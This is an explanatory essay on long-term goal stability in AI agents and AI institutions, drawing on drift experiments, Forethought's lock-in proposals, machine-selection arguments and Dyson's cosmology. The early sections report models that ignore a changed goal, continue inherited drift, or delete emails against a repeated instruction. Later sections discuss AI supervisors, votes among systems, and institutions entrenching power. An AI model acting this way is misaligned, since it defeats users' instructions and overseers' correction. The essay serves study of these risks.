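In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the pressure test with newer models, which showed almost no drift over 30 steps. They then let GPT-4o mini run the fund for 30 steps, during which it drifted, before the newer models took over with its history in their context. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift. The versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reason before answering usually recognised the right goal but had trouble returning to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini recovered consistently.

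In another test, each model pursued profit for 15 steps, and then the researchers changed the goal in the system prompt to cutting emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, because the record of their past behaviour influenced them more than the clearly written new goal.

These experiments distinguish between preserving a goal's wording and preserving the rule an agent acts on. They also suggest that replacing an agent's model is risky because the new model may copy its predecessor's mistakes. The evidence is still limited. Menon and colleagues used ten runs per experiment in the fund and five in a simulated emergency room. The effect of an inherited history was quite different in the emergency room. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and current models may be less susceptible.

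### When forgetting helps

An agent with limited computing power can also perform worse if it remembers too much. Rice Business Wisdom's *How Does AI Decide What Is Worth Remembering?* describes experiments by Yueyang Liu of Rice University and colleagues at Stanford, who trained neural networks on a changing series of digit-recognition tasks. One agent could keep a million past examples to train on, and another only 1,000. When old tasks never returned, the agent with the smaller memory did as well as the one with the larger memory. An agent whose network the researchers periodically wiped could also keep up if recurring tasks lasted long enough for it to relearn them.

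Under tighter computing limits, the agents with larger memories became worse at learning new tasks, a problem researchers call loss of plasticity. Liu and colleagues recommend keeping information that stays useful and discarding the rest.

This is good advice for routine experience, and it would also reduce the clutter that harmed plain retrieval in AgingBench. But durable information is hard to recognise. A seed-bank agent might need the record of a particular vault only once in a century, and a prohibition can go unused for years before it prevents a disaster. The model that writes the summary has to make this distinction, and in the compaction experiments it often did so badly.

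Du and Zhao's *Entropic Memory* describes a system that moves information from a short-term buffer to a long-term store, using a formula that weighs each item's usefulness against a measure of disorder in the store. The system chooses partly at random what to replace. In a simulated environment where half the observations were irrelevant, the agent's survival rate rose only from 0.24 to 0.28. When 30% were irrelevant, the method did no better than keeping the most important items. The test provides little evidence about goals.

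### Which repairs work

The most effective repair for lost instructions is to store them separately from the summary. Wang and colleagues had a small language model read each user message and copy any standing instructions into a list, which a program attached to the summary after compaction. Over 90% of the instructions survived. On questions with two possible answers, agents with the list chose the permitted answer 93% to 96% of the time, compared with about 54% without it, which is barely better than guessing.

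Saving the full text is less reliable by itself, because the agent has to notice that something is missing and then find it. When Salle and colleagues saved the complete history to a file and told the agent where it was, task scores did not improve. They did not report whether doing so saved any of the rules. The agent may also be unable to open the file. *The locked chat* (EshAlora, 2026) describes a story of more than 6,000 messages written with Claude models. After a compaction, Claude Opus 5.5 guessed wrongly about a recent scene and could not open the older text, so EshAlora had to retell the important events.

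A separate list captures what users say, but not what the agent has learned from its own work. Users will also change or withdraw instructions over the years. If the list keeps every version, an agent may follow an outdated one, as the systems that kept everything often did in AgingBench. A model can tidy the list, but it can also delete something that still applies.

A list also can't make the agent obey. In the inbox experiment, the agent deleted emails in 13 sessions just after the user had repeated the instruction. For a rule as simple as Yue's, it would be safer for the email program to block any deletion she hasn't confirmed, which would work even if the agent forgot or ignored the rule. But a program can't so easily check a goal such as keeping as many species viable as possible, because somebody has to judge whether each decision serves it.

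## AI institutions designed to keep their goals fixed

The first half of Forethought's argument in *AGI and Lock-in* covers storage, but even with perfect storage, goals can change through correct processing. Whoever judges whether an agent's decisions serve a broad goal will learn things over the centuries that may change that judgement. In the second half, Forethought proposes giving the job of judging to an institution of AI systems that pursue one goal, divide up the tasks and check one another.

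### The claim and its conditions

Forethought claims that AI institutions could pursue almost any chosen values for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions, if several conditions are met. The builders would first have to solve the alignment problem of making an AI system pursue the goals they intend. Forethought thinks solving an easier version would be enough, since the institution would need only human-level AI and could use slow, expensive methods. The institution would also need uncontested economic and military power, and values that give it a reason to keep that power. Even then, an alien civilisation or the end of usable resources could stop it.

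Forethought is less confident that an institution could keep its goals constant than that it could store information or defend itself. It knows of no credible objection to complete stability, but cannot rule out every source of drift. It is most confident about stability over millions of years on Earth, which an institution could survive in complete stagnation. Lasting for trillions of years would require leaving Earth, which takes some technological progress, and might involve meeting aliens. Leaving aliens aside, Forethought thinks it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years.

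An institution is likely to last a million years only if its risk of failure is tiny or keeps falling. At a constant risk of 1% per century, it would have practically no chance of lasting that long. For a 99% chance, the constant risk would have to be about one in a million per century. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) discusses the common objection that the effects of today's actions "wash out" over long enough periods, and this calculation is one way to state it.

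But if the risk were 1% in the first century and halved every century after that, the total risk for all time would stay below 2%. In *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2025) uses "lock-in escape velocity" for the way a short period of entrenched power can turn into a longer one. Forethought describes a similar path, in which a ruling group first secures a few decades of stability and then uses them to secure a few hundred years.

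Critics doubt that the risk would keep falling. They disagree with Forethought mainly about whether designers can separate an agent's goals from its knowledge, whether the systems that correct drift can detect every harmful change, and whether competition would continue.

### Goals in a file and goals mixed with knowledge

Decision theory usually separates values from beliefs about facts, as the Foresight Institute's *Value Drift & Paretotropism* notes in its summary of a talk by the economist Robin Hanson. An agent built that way could keep its utility function in one file and everything it learned in others. Learning would never change the utility function, so a few extra copies would protect it, and the institution would need few other precautions.

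Human minds seem to work differently. Forethought describes people's values as spread across many intuitions, rules of thumb and patterns of thought, so a new experience can shift them without anyone intending it.

AI systems may not keep their values in one place and consult them for every decision. *Agent-ValueBench* (2026) gave four language models the same value conflicts in two forms, as multiple-choice questions and as tasks to carry out as an agent. The same model showed very different priorities in the two forms. Some of the difference may come from the scoring, since a chosen answer and a series of actions are different kinds of evidence. Still, if a model consulted one stored set of values every time, its answers and actions should agree more closely than they did.

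Hanson (2022), in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, doubts that AI will keep its values in a separate module and argues that an immortal agent need not have stable values. Firms, cities and nations can outlive all their members, yet their values often change greatly. Nations may change because people die and others take their place, which would not happen to AI, but ending death might not make values much more stable. Forethought mentions an analysis by Anders Sandberg in which the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing.

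Forethought doesn't assume that designers can separate goals from knowledge, and most of its remedies are for AI in which the two are mixed.

### When the concepts in a goal change

Even a goal stored in its own file depends on knowledge, because its words refer to concepts that the agent has learned. An agent's ontology is the set of things and states in its model of the world. If the agent replaces its ontology, a goal defined in the old one may have no clear meaning in the new one. De Blanc (2011) calls this problem an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. In his example, an agent that learned classical physics has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. When the agent switches to quantum physics, its new model may contain no atoms for that definition to refer to.

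De Blanc tried out a solution on a much smaller case. An agent believes that it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc's method matches each new cell s to the old cells r with probabilities φ(r|s), and gives the new cell the average value of its matches:

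U_new(s) = Σ φ(r|s) × U_old(r)

To find φ, a program also builds a matching in the opposite direction and adjusts both until each model can substitute for the other. If the agent translates its position into the old model, predicts the effect of a move there, and translates the result back, the answer should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The two models' predictions of what the agent will see should also match.

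The table shows the best result of ten runs. The last column applies the same matches to the goal of standing in the second cell from the left, which de Blanc didn't test.

| Cell in the new corridor | Matching old cell | Value if the goal was the right end | Value if the goal was the second cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | 0.5 |
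| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The original goal does not change, but the other goal becomes ambiguous because the agent now gives half marks for standing in the middle cell. In other runs, the program got stuck on several worse solutions, and an agent that adopted one of these might have ended up with a different goal.

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. Real changes in science are also much harder to match than one extra cell. An agent could avoid the crisis by defining its goal in terms of its inputs, as AIXI does with its reward, because the inputs stay the same whatever the agent believes. De Blanc rejects this option because a reward is only a proxy for what the designers want to happen in the world, and the agent might tamper with it.

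The seed-bank agent would face a small ontological crisis every time botanists revised their classification. If they split one species into three, the same seeds would count three times as much towards the goal of keeping as many species viable as possible, even though the goal's wording had not changed.

### Judges that start afresh

Forethought suggests using the stored mind as a judge in unclear cases, with a new copy of the original started for each question. Each judge has learned nothing since its creation, so it can't have drifted, and the institution tells it only what it needs to decide the case. Mistakes don't build up from one judge to the next, as they can in repeated compaction, because every judge works from the founders' concepts rather than an earlier judge's interpretation of them.

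Briefing the judge is the difficult part. Thousands of years from now, the institution might ask a judge from this century whether a digital genome counts as a seed. The judge would first have to learn a great deal of biology, and the choice or order of facts might sway the answer. Forethought therefore proposes starting many copies of the judge and giving each a different summary. Some copies could advise on how to brief the others, and all would then compare their conclusions.

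Forethought lists three grounds for suspecting that a judge's values have drifted while it learned about the case:

- The judge's wishes plainly contradict the original values.
- A copy that knows less hears a short, accurate account of the judge's reasoning and is confident that the judge has broken a rule the copy never wanted broken.
- The verdict depends on something that the judge itself considers irrelevant, such as the order in which it heard the arguments.

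If a question kept setting off these alarms, the institution could choose an option that was clearly not catastrophic and stop considering the question. It could build simple AI systems to recognise the troublesome argument and keep it away from everyone else. At the extreme, it could ban philosophy, or halt technological progress so that new kinds of question never came up. Forethought points out that even incoherent values could last this way, because nobody would examine them. But an institution that halted technology too early might be unable to leave Earth before the planet became uninhabitable.

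The alarms show that copies disagree, but not which copy is right. A copy that knows less might reject a conclusion only because it lacks the facts that justify it. As the world grows less like the one the judge knew, the briefings will get longer, so whoever writes them will gain influence over the verdict.

### Resets, supervisors and votes

The systems that do the daily work have to learn, so they can't start afresh for every decision. If a task needs little background, the institution could reset the system doing it often to a well-tested state. For long tasks such as research, supervisors that had spent much less time on the subject would have to approve every new idea or design. The institution would also test its systems' loyalty repeatedly.

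Several similar systems could do the same job and vote on each decision. If each of five systems independently had a 1% chance of getting a decision wrong through drift, the majority would be wrong about once in 100,000 decisions. But systems that begin with the same weights and read the same persuasive argument might all drift in the same direction, a common-cause failure in which they would vote unanimously for the wrong decision. Forethought relies on voting only against drift that is effectively random.

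An institution with a complicated goal could also have one central group of judges interpret it, and require every other system only to do what the judges want. Supervisors would then need to check only whether a worker could predict the judges' views and was trying to follow them, not whether it understood the whole goal. A worker in an unfamiliar situation would ask the judges for guidance. Forethought acknowledges that this creates a single point of failure, and suggests having several groups of judges that settle their disagreements before anyone acts.

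The supervisors are part of the institution, so the institution is still examining itself. *Principled Limitations on Self-Representation for Generic Physical Systems* (Fields, Glazebrook and Levin, 2024) proves that any physical system is severely limited in how far it can observe, represent or control itself. Giving the supervisors more powers doesn't remove this limit. The theorem rules out perfect self-knowledge, but an institution only needs to notice changes that would damage its goals, and nobody has proved whether it can.

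### Why old systems grow fragile

Hanson argues in *More than death, fear decay* that complex systems decay because they adapt. An owner willing to pay for new parts can keep a car in nearly original condition indefinitely. But the parts of a firm, a legal system or a large program have adjusted to one another over the years, so nobody can simply replace an old part with a new one. Hanson's general hypothesis in *Why Does Software Rot?* is that a system that adapts to one context becomes more fragile and harder to adapt to another. He thinks people who imagine an eternal AI with constant values haven't sufficiently considered this rot.

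The computer scientist Daniel Lemire disagrees, and Hanson quotes his counterexamples. One is the Linux operating system, whose core Linus Torvalds wrote for personal computers with Intel's 386 processor. After decades of updates, Linux runs much of the internet and is the basis for Android phones, and Lemire considers it thousands of times more flexible than it was. Hanson replies that people can change a system's content without disturbing the rest, but not its architecture. He thinks software like Linux grew large because its architecture suited a stable problem, and that programmers mostly have to start again when a problem needs a different architecture.

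If Hanson is right, ageing would threaten an institution's competence more than its goals. A goal built into the architecture would become harder to change as the institution grew around it. The seed-bank agent might remain fully committed to preserving its seeds while losing the ability to cope with a new plant disease.

Resets would help with part of this problem. Hanson has guessed that software copies of human brains would become fragile after a few centuries of experience, and that fresh copies of young people would have to replace them. But a fresh mind would still have to work with the institution's old laws, software and factories.

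Hanson sees one clear exception to the pattern in generalist species, which can live in many environments and have stayed adaptable over eons even though their individual members age. He suspects that these species continually devote substantial resources to avoiding rot, and that species which didn't do so died out. An institution of exact copies couldn't rely on the same process, because selection requires variation.

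### Selection among parts and copies

Selection could also be a danger to the institution. Remmelt Ellen (2023), in *The Control Problem*, presents an argument by Forrest Landry, a systems theorist, that no method could keep self-maintaining machinery safe for humans in the long term. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Parts wear out, so machinery that maintains itself has to make new ones. For this it needs mines, chemical plants and chip factories.
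2. The parts vary, because the machinery keeps learning new code and producing new hardware.
3. Some variants happen to affect their surroundings in ways that help to maintain or copy them. These variants become more common, whether or not any system planned it.
4. To prevent this, a control system must detect the effects of the parts, model them, simulate what will follow, compare the result with its goals, and correct it. It can do each step only partly, and the gaps compound.
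5. The surroundings therefore change to suit machines. Producing silicon for chips, for example, takes temperatures above 1,400 °C, and the conditions that machines need would eventually kill people.

Ellen's example is the parasite *Toxoplasma*. It gets into a rat's brain and makes the smell of cat urine attractive, so a cat eats the rat and the parasite reproduces in the cat. Being far more capable than the parasite doesn't protect the rat.

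Ellen adds that correction could make matters worse, because a control system removes the harmful variants it detects and leaves the ones it cannot detect free to spread. Landry estimates that selection would cause extinction across the whole ecosystem in less than 500 years. Ellen gives reasons to expect a fast process, such as how quickly machines can copy code and build new hardware, but gives no calculation.

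Others make a simpler argument that doesn't depend on what machines need. Random errors have no preferred direction, but selection can still filter them. If an error makes a program copy itself slightly more often, that program's descendants become more common. With a 1% advantage per round of copying, a variant that starts as one copy in a million would make up half the population after about 1,400 rounds.

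Forethought answers that exact copying leaves selection little variation to act on. Viruses evolve because of mistakes in copying their genes, and digital error correction can make such mistakes extremely rare. If the institution checked every copy against a 256-bit digest, for example, a random error would have about a 1 in 10⁷⁷ chance of going undetected. The institution could also restore every program to the original after each 100 rounds, in which case the variant would grow from one copy in a million to fewer than three in a million before the reset removed it.

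This answer is convincing for stored programs but weaker for everything else that changes. Forethought accepts that AI systems with different experiences would still differ, though it expects the differences to be small and supervision to reduce them further. A reset also doesn't restore factories, hardware designs or working procedures, and Landry and Ellen's argument is most plausible for these. *Designing for perpetual control*, a similar later essay, raises the question of whether keeping the most important code stable would be enough if the rest of the machine kept changing.

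The essay also suggests that if only a tiny fraction of possible changes are safe, a machine that keeps modifying itself will eventually make an unsafe one. That doesn't follow if the machine's ability to avoid unsafe changes improves fast enough, as in the example where the risk halves every century.

The argument about undetectable variants is also limited, because a variant with no noticeable effects does little harm, and its effects become easier to notice as they grow. The serious danger comes from a change that stays hidden until the institution can no longer reverse it. Ellen's test is whether more control is possible than is necessary. The essay lists many limits on control but doesn't measure how much is possible or how much is necessary, and it leaves out the formal reasoning.

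In the LessWrong discussion of *The Control Problem*, a critic argues that Landry and Ellen have shown at most that the problem is unsolvable in practice. The critic says machines might become so robust that nobody would expect a failure even on geological timescales, and also points to India, where a religious majority has refused for many generations to eat cows, although they could. Ellen replies that such comparisons with humans are misleading and that practical unsolvability would be reason enough to restrict AI development.

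The argument also applies to some goals more than others. The seed-bank agent's goal depends on a planet where plants can grow, so it conflicts with the needs of machines in a way that preserving a data archive would not.

### Whether competition would last

An institution's values can also lose influence without changing, if rivals with other values outgrow it. Hanson can easily imagine a world where many immortal agents compete and the fittest values become the most common. Forethought agrees that competition has selected values this way in the past. For instance, farming let people live in larger groups and favoured societies that accepted hierarchy.

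But Forethought argues that such advantages matter only when rivals start out roughly equal. A dominant institution could stop anyone else from building weapons of mass destruction, setting up a comparable power or settling other parts of space. If necessary, it could assign an AI system to watch each person. Forethought estimates that in 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent computing power similar to a human brain's, and expects the price to fall a great deal.

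Hanson thinks a single power could become so dominant only through an AI that very quickly outgrew the rest of the world combined, which he considers unlikely. Forethought's claim doesn't depend on such an AI, because it also covers an institution that most of the world's powers agree to set up. Much of this disagreement is about what will happen, whereas *AGI and Lock-in* is mainly about what is feasible. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* expresses little confidence that AI-enforced institutions and similar developments will occur, but considers them likely enough to prepare for.

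The two sides disagree less about aliens. Hanson expects any power that dominated Earth to face alien competition in roughly a billion years, and Forethought cites a model in which humanity would probably not even see another civilisation for billions of years. Either estimate allows for millions of years of stability. Stability for trillions of years would depend on whether the institution could defend its territory.

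A dominant institution can also face internal competition. Its departments can compete for resources, and branches in distant galaxies would be too far apart to consult one another. Forethought expects each branch to keep the original values and to settle any differences by rules fixed in advance. It is again unclear whether the branches' own supervisors could prevent drift.

### What a fixed goal would prevent

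The methods that block unwanted drift would also block moral learning. If people in 1700 had been able to build such an institution, it might still be enforcing slavery. Forethought warns that locking in bad values could be an existential catastrophe. It suggests that a good institution might resist every source of change except a few that its founders endorsed, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. The institution would then have to distinguish moral reflection from unwanted drift, which is the same problem its judges face when a better-informed copy disagrees with the original.

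Moral reflection might also lead every institution to similar conclusions, whatever values it started with. Forethought says its claim about preserving many different values would then hold only for institutions that refused to pursue some philosophical questions.

MacAskill has proposed a "long reflection", a safe period, perhaps centuries long, in which people would debate what a good future looks like before doing anything irreversible. Hanson warns that a central power strong enough to protect this debate by limiting competition between nations could itself end up fixing values.

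Resetting a human mind would be a serious wrong, and Forethought allows that resetting an AI system might be wrong too if its welfare matters.

Formation Research wants to use restarts for the opposite purpose, to end the control of an AI that has locked in bad values. A restart brings back the goals the AI had at an earlier point, so by itself it would undo only the values the AI had picked up since then. If the AI had bad values from the beginning, other people would have to take control before it recovered.

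## Thinking forever with finite energy and memory

Forethought's institution might last for trillions of years, until usable resources ran out. In *Time without end* (1979), the physicist Freeman Dyson calculated that an agent could go on thinking forever with a finite amount of energy. His critics replied that it would eventually run out of memory, working parts or places to send its heat.

### Slowing down as the universe cools

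Dyson wrote about living things, but his argument covers any agent that processes information, because he assumed that consciousness depends on a creature's structure and not on its material. Under that assumption, life could move into a computer or a cloud of dust. He also assumed that protons never decay and that the universe will expand forever at an ever slower rate. Nobody in 1979 had evidence that the expansion was speeding up.

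The calculation rests on a scaling law. Copy a creature so that all its internal energies are smaller by some factor, and make its surroundings colder by the same factor. According to Dyson's hypothesis, the copy will have the same experiences, but more slowly by that factor. He therefore measured an agent's life in subjective time, which counts moments of thought:

u = f ∫ T dt

T is the agent's temperature, and the constant f makes one moment last about a second at 300 kelvin.

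Each moment produces a fixed amount of entropy, Q, which Dyson put at about 10²³ bits for a person and 10³³ bits for humanity. The colder the agent, the less heat this entropy carries away. The agent's power consumption is

power = kfQT²

One factor of T comes from the energy cost of each thought and the other from the speed of thinking. Halving the temperature halves the number of thoughts per year but cuts the energy used per year to a quarter. An agent that cools at the right rate can therefore have infinitely many thoughts on a finite supply of energy. In the same way, the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, while the sum of the squares, 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, never reaches 2.

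### Sleeping to shed heat

The agent also has to radiate its waste heat into space. Dyson derived an upper limit on the power that a given number of electrons can radiate, which falls as T³. Halving the temperature cuts the agent's heat output to a quarter but the radiator's limit to an eighth. Below some temperature the agent can't shed its heat fast enough, so it has to stop cooling. Its power consumption then stays constant, and any finite supply of energy eventually runs out.

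Dyson's solution was hibernation, in which the agent sleeps at a very low temperature, using almost no energy, while its radiator stays warm and continues to shed heat. If the fraction of time the agent spends awake falls in proportion to T, its average heat output also falls as T³, and the radiator can shed all of it.

Suppose the temperature falls as t^(−α). The agent then has thoughts at a rate proportional to t^(−2α) and uses energy at a rate proportional to t^(−3α). The total number of thoughts is infinite if α is at most 1/2, and the total energy is finite if α is more than 1/3. Dyson chose 3/8, which gives the following schedule:

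| Age of the universe (today = 1) | Working temperature | Time awake | Subjective time so far (today = 1) | Energy still unused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 K | 100% | 1 | 100% |
| 10,000 | 9.5 K | 3.2% | 10 | 32% |
| 100 million | 0.3 K | 0.1% | 100 | 10% |

Dyson estimated that a society as complex as humanity could survive forever on about as much energy as the Sun radiates in eight hours. He called his conclusions preliminary, and he had no design for an agent that could work at the low temperatures this would require.

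### A memory that keeps growing

Dyson thought immortality hardly worthwhile if one must eventually erase all trace of one's origins to make room for new experience. An agent could reserve a fixed part of its memory for its founding goals. But everything it learned later, including how it had applied those goals in past cases, would have to share the remaining space.

The number of available atoms limits the capacity of a digital memory. Dyson therefore proposed an analogue memory, which stores information in a quantity that can vary continuously, such as the angle between two stars. Its capacity is the number of binary digits to which the angle can be measured, and he argued that this number grows as the logarithm of time while the universe expands and the stars move apart.

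If the precision improves in proportion to time, each angle gains one bit whenever the age of the universe doubles. A thousand angles would gain a thousand bits over the next 14 billion years, and another thousand over the 28 billion after that. Dyson accepted that this would severely limit how fast a civilisation could add to its permanent knowledge.

He didn't explain how to stop small errors from building up in such an archive, the problem that led Forethought to prefer digital storage. Spare copies stored as further digits of the same angle would give little protection, because a disturbance large enough to change one digit would scramble all the finer ones.

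### Krauss and Starkman's objections

In 1998 two teams of astronomers found that the expansion of the universe is accelerating. They attributed this to dark energy, an unexplained property of empty space that pushes galaxies apart. The simplest form is a cosmological constant, whose density never changes. In *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* (2000), Krauss and Starkman argued that Dyson's plan fails in a universe with a cosmological constant, and probably in any other.

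Krauss and Starkman first considered the supply of energy. In an accelerating universe, galaxies that are distant enough recede so fast that nothing sent from them now will ever reach an observer. The boundary beyond which this happens is called a horizon, and they put it about 18 billion light years away. An agent can collect only the finite amount of energy inside it.

If the universe's expansion were slowing down, more matter would keep coming into view, but it would also be spreading out. To collect an infinite amount, the volume that each tonne of mining machinery searched per year would have to grow at least in proportion to time. Krauss and Starkman argue that no known force reaches that far. Gravity has the longest useful range, and in most models of the universe it can gather only a finite mass around any object. In the one exception, the collected matter may end up inside a black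 hole.

Dyson's plan needs only finite energy, so a finite supply doesn't refute it. But a finite supply also limits the material available for radiators, spare parts and memory. Krauss and Starkman calculate that the supply could in principle support metabolisms like ours for more than 10⁵⁰ years.

Quantum theory predicts that a horizon gives off faint radiation, as the edge of a black hole does. With a cosmological constant, this radiation has a fixed temperature of about 3 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin. An agent can't stay colder than that without using energy for refrigeration, so each thought requires a minimum amount of energy, and a finite supply allows only a finite number of thoughts.

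Krauss and Starkman's *Universal Limits on Computation* (2004) calculates that an observer who started today could collect a total of about 3.5 × 10⁶⁷ joules by sending out machines at nearly the speed of light to convert matter into radiation and beam it home. Dividing this by the minimum energy per bit under Landauer's principle, at the horizon's temperature, gives a limit of 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ bits that the observer could ever process. At Dyson's value of Q for humanity, that would allow about 10⁸⁷ moments of thought.

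Hibernation also needs an alarm clock. The clock has to run while the agent sleeps, so it uses energy and has a minimum working temperature of its own. It will eventually break, through chance or quantum effects, and a sleeping agent can't repair it. More clocks would help, but the material to build them is finite. Krauss and Starkman add that the agent itself could fail in the same way.

Their remaining objections concern memory. Computation doesn't have to release heat if it is slow and reversible. But an agent with a finite memory that keeps making new observations must erase old ones, and erasure releases heat. Without erasure, it could only carry on what they call an "eternal reshuffling of the same data".

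Each release of heat also leaves the agent in a lower energy state, so thinking forever would require an endless series of lower states. A finite system of fixed size has a lowest energy state, and the gap between it and the next state doesn't shrink. Once the temperature falls far below this gap, the system can hold some information but can no longer process it.

### Dyson's reply

In *Is Life Analog or Digital?*, Dyson (2001) conceded that this last argument holds for digital life, which stores information in separate states with fixed gaps between them, but maintained that analogue life could escape it. His example was the Black Cloud from a science-fiction novel by the astronomer Fred Hoyle, an intelligent cloud of dust grains that interact through electric and magnetic forces. The cloud expands as it cools, and the number of quantum states open to each grain grows as the cloud's size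 to the power 3/2, so new, lower energy levels keep becoming available.

By this formula, each grain gains one and a half bits of capacity every time the cloud doubles in size, so capacity again grows logarithmically, as with the angles between stars. The reply meets the objections about fixed capacity and the lowest energy state, but Dyson's essay does not answer the one about alarm clocks. Krauss said that nobody knows whether such a life form can exist, according to Overbye (2002) in *The Universe Might Last Forever, Astronomers Say, but Life Might Not*.

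A cosmological constant would also keep the cloud from thinking forever, because the cloud could not cool below the horizon's temperature or expand beyond the horizon. Overbye reports that Dyson agreed with the gloomy view of life in an accelerating universe and disputed only the case without acceleration. *The Beginning and the End* (2013) cites a 2004 text by Dyson for the same concession. Dyson still hoped that the observations might be wrong, or that our descendants might rearrange galaxies to keep more of them within reach.

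Other physicists have looked for ways around parts of the argument. *Dark Energy and Life's Ultimate Future* describes Barrow and Hervik's argument that slight differences in the universe's expansion from one direction to another would create temperature differences that could power a computer for as long as one likes. Freese and Kinney showed in *The Ultimate Fate of Life in an Accelerating Universe* (2002) that Dyson's plan might still work in a universe whose expansion is accelerating if dark energy is not a cosmological constant.

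Freese and Kinney describe dark energy by w, the ratio of its pressure to its energy density. A cosmological constant has w = −1 exactly. For any constant w between −1 and −1/3, the expansion still accelerates, but the horizon keeps growing and its temperature falls as 1/t, which is faster than an agent on Dyson's schedule needs to cool. A growing horizon might also supply new low-energy states, although they call this argument speculative. They accept that, as long as the acceleration lasted, a finite system could store only finitely many memories, because it could never reach more material to build with.

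### Whether dark energy is constant

The outcome therefore depends partly on whether dark energy is constant, which astronomers are now debating. The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), on a telescope in Arizona, maps galaxies to measure how fast the universe expanded at different times. In March 2025, its team released an analysis of about 14 million galaxies and quasars which suggested that dark energy is weakening.

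Astronomers state the strength of such evidence in sigma. Chance alone would produce a 3-sigma result about once in 370 tries, and physicists usually wait for 5 sigma before announcing a discovery. According to Centrum.cz's *47 milionů galaxií na jedné mapě*, the DESI data alone differed from a cosmological constant by 2.3 sigma. Adding the cosmic microwave background, the radiation left over from the early universe, raised this to 3.1 sigma. Adding exploding stars (supernovae) gave between 2.8 and 4.2 sigma, depending on the supernova catalogue.

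*Supernovae Unite* (2026) combined 2,884 supernovae with the other data and found a 3.3-sigma preference for changing dark energy. A Bayesian comparison of the same models, which penalises the more flexible one, showed only a weak preference. In the best fit, w is −0.86 today and rising. If the fitted formula continued to hold, dark energy would stop accelerating the expansion before the universe had doubled in size. But astronomers chose the formula to describe the past, so it is a poor guide to the future.

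*Universal distance modes from DESI BAO and Type Ia supernovae* (2026) instead attributes the signal to data sets giving different values for the amount of matter in the universe. With that difference separated out, the DESI data give w = −0.94 ± 0.05 for the period they measure best, which is compatible with constant dark energy. In *Dark energy could be fading*, Schilling (2026) found leading cosmologists divided. Catherine Heymans is very convinced that the expansion differs from the standard prediction, while George Efstathiou is confident that the DESI team has misinterpreted its data. DESI's full five-year analysis, with 47 million galaxies and quasars, is due in 2027.

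A cosmological constant is still a reasonable assumption, but a less secure one than when Krauss and Starkman wrote. Fading dark energy wouldn't necessarily help an agent. If it faded enough for gravity to dominate, the universe could collapse, and Dyson found no way to live forever in a collapsing universe, because an infinite subjective life there would take infinite energy.

### Why a fixed memory must repeat itself

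Even with unlimited energy, an agent with a fixed memory would run out of new things to do. Anders Sandberg (1998) gave a short proof in a mailing list post, *Re: Life in an Open Universe*. A memory of N bits has 2^N possible states. Suppose the agent is deterministic and receives no new input, and the N bits include everything that affects its next step. After at most 2^N steps, it must return to an earlier state. From there it does what it did last time, so it repeats the same loop forever.

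An agent with 10 bits of memory enters a loop within 1,024 steps. Each extra bit doubles the number of available states, so an agent that never repeats a state needs at least log₂ t bits of memory by step t. With less, it can't even count its own steps, because a counter of fixed length eventually returns to zero.

Logarithmic growth in memory is very slow, and Dyson's analogue memory would easily provide it. On his schedule, the number of thoughts doubles each time the universe becomes 16 times older. If each thought takes a fixed number of steps, each doubling requires one more bit of memory, while a single angle between stars could store four more bits.

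In a universe with a cosmological constant, an agent with only 400 bits (50 bytes) of memory would run out of energy before it had to repeat a state. The limit of 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ bits processed is smaller than 2⁴⁰⁰, the number of states 400 bits can take, so an agent that changed at least one bit at every step would have fewer steps than available states.

New input can break the loop, but it doesn't remove the limit on memory. If two different pasts leave the agent in the same state, it can no longer tell which one happened. Noise can also break the loop, though a finite noisy system eventually forgets how it started.

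An agent whose behavior loops can still meet its goal. The seed-bank agent could test, dry and replant the same seeds in the same order forever and keep every species viable. But it could not accumulate knowledge without limit, or respond differently to each of an endless series of new diseases.

### How fast the copies must multiply

A goal takes a fixed amount of space, so an agent could keep one forever without an ever-growing record of its life. What it needs is protection that keeps improving. Let r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on be the risks of corruption in successive years, each given that the goal has survived so far. The chance of keeping the goal forever is

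(1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)(1 − r₃)…

If the risk is the same every year, this product is zero, however small the risk. If every risk is below 100%, the product is above zero exactly when the risks add up to a finite total.

A goal can last forever only if the yearly risk of losing it falls fast enough for the risks to have a finite sum. If the risk in year n is 1%/n, the sum is infinite and the goal is certain to be lost eventually. If the risk is 1%/n², the sum is about 1.6%, so the goal has about a 98% chance of lasting forever. Even with the first schedule, the goal has a 10% chance of surviving for 10¹⁰⁰ years.

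Eubanks (2008), in *Survival Strategies*, applied this reasoning to backup copies. Suppose a hard drive has a 50% chance of failing each year, and an owner starts with one drive, adds another every year and replaces any that fail. The data then have a 28.9% chance of lasting forever. Sandberg and Armstrong (2012), in *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, proved that the number of copies can grow much more slowly, in proportion to the logarithm of time.

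Both works assume that one surviving copy is enough, which is true if the agent can tell a good copy from a bad one. A corrupted goal may look as valid as the original, so an agent with no trusted reference has to accept the version that most copies share. The rest of this calculation extends their argument to that case and does not come from either work.

Suppose the agent keeps n copies of its goal, with n odd, and holds a majority vote like Finnveden's at the end of each year. Each copy has a probability p of corruption in a given year, independently of the others. When p is below one half, a standard bound gives

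yearly risk ≤ [4p(1 − p)]^(n/2)

With p = 1%, each extra pair of copies cuts the risk by a factor of at least 25. The agent can therefore start with five copies and add two whenever its age grows tenfold:

| Years | Copies | Risk per year | Risk over the whole period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 5 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.010% |
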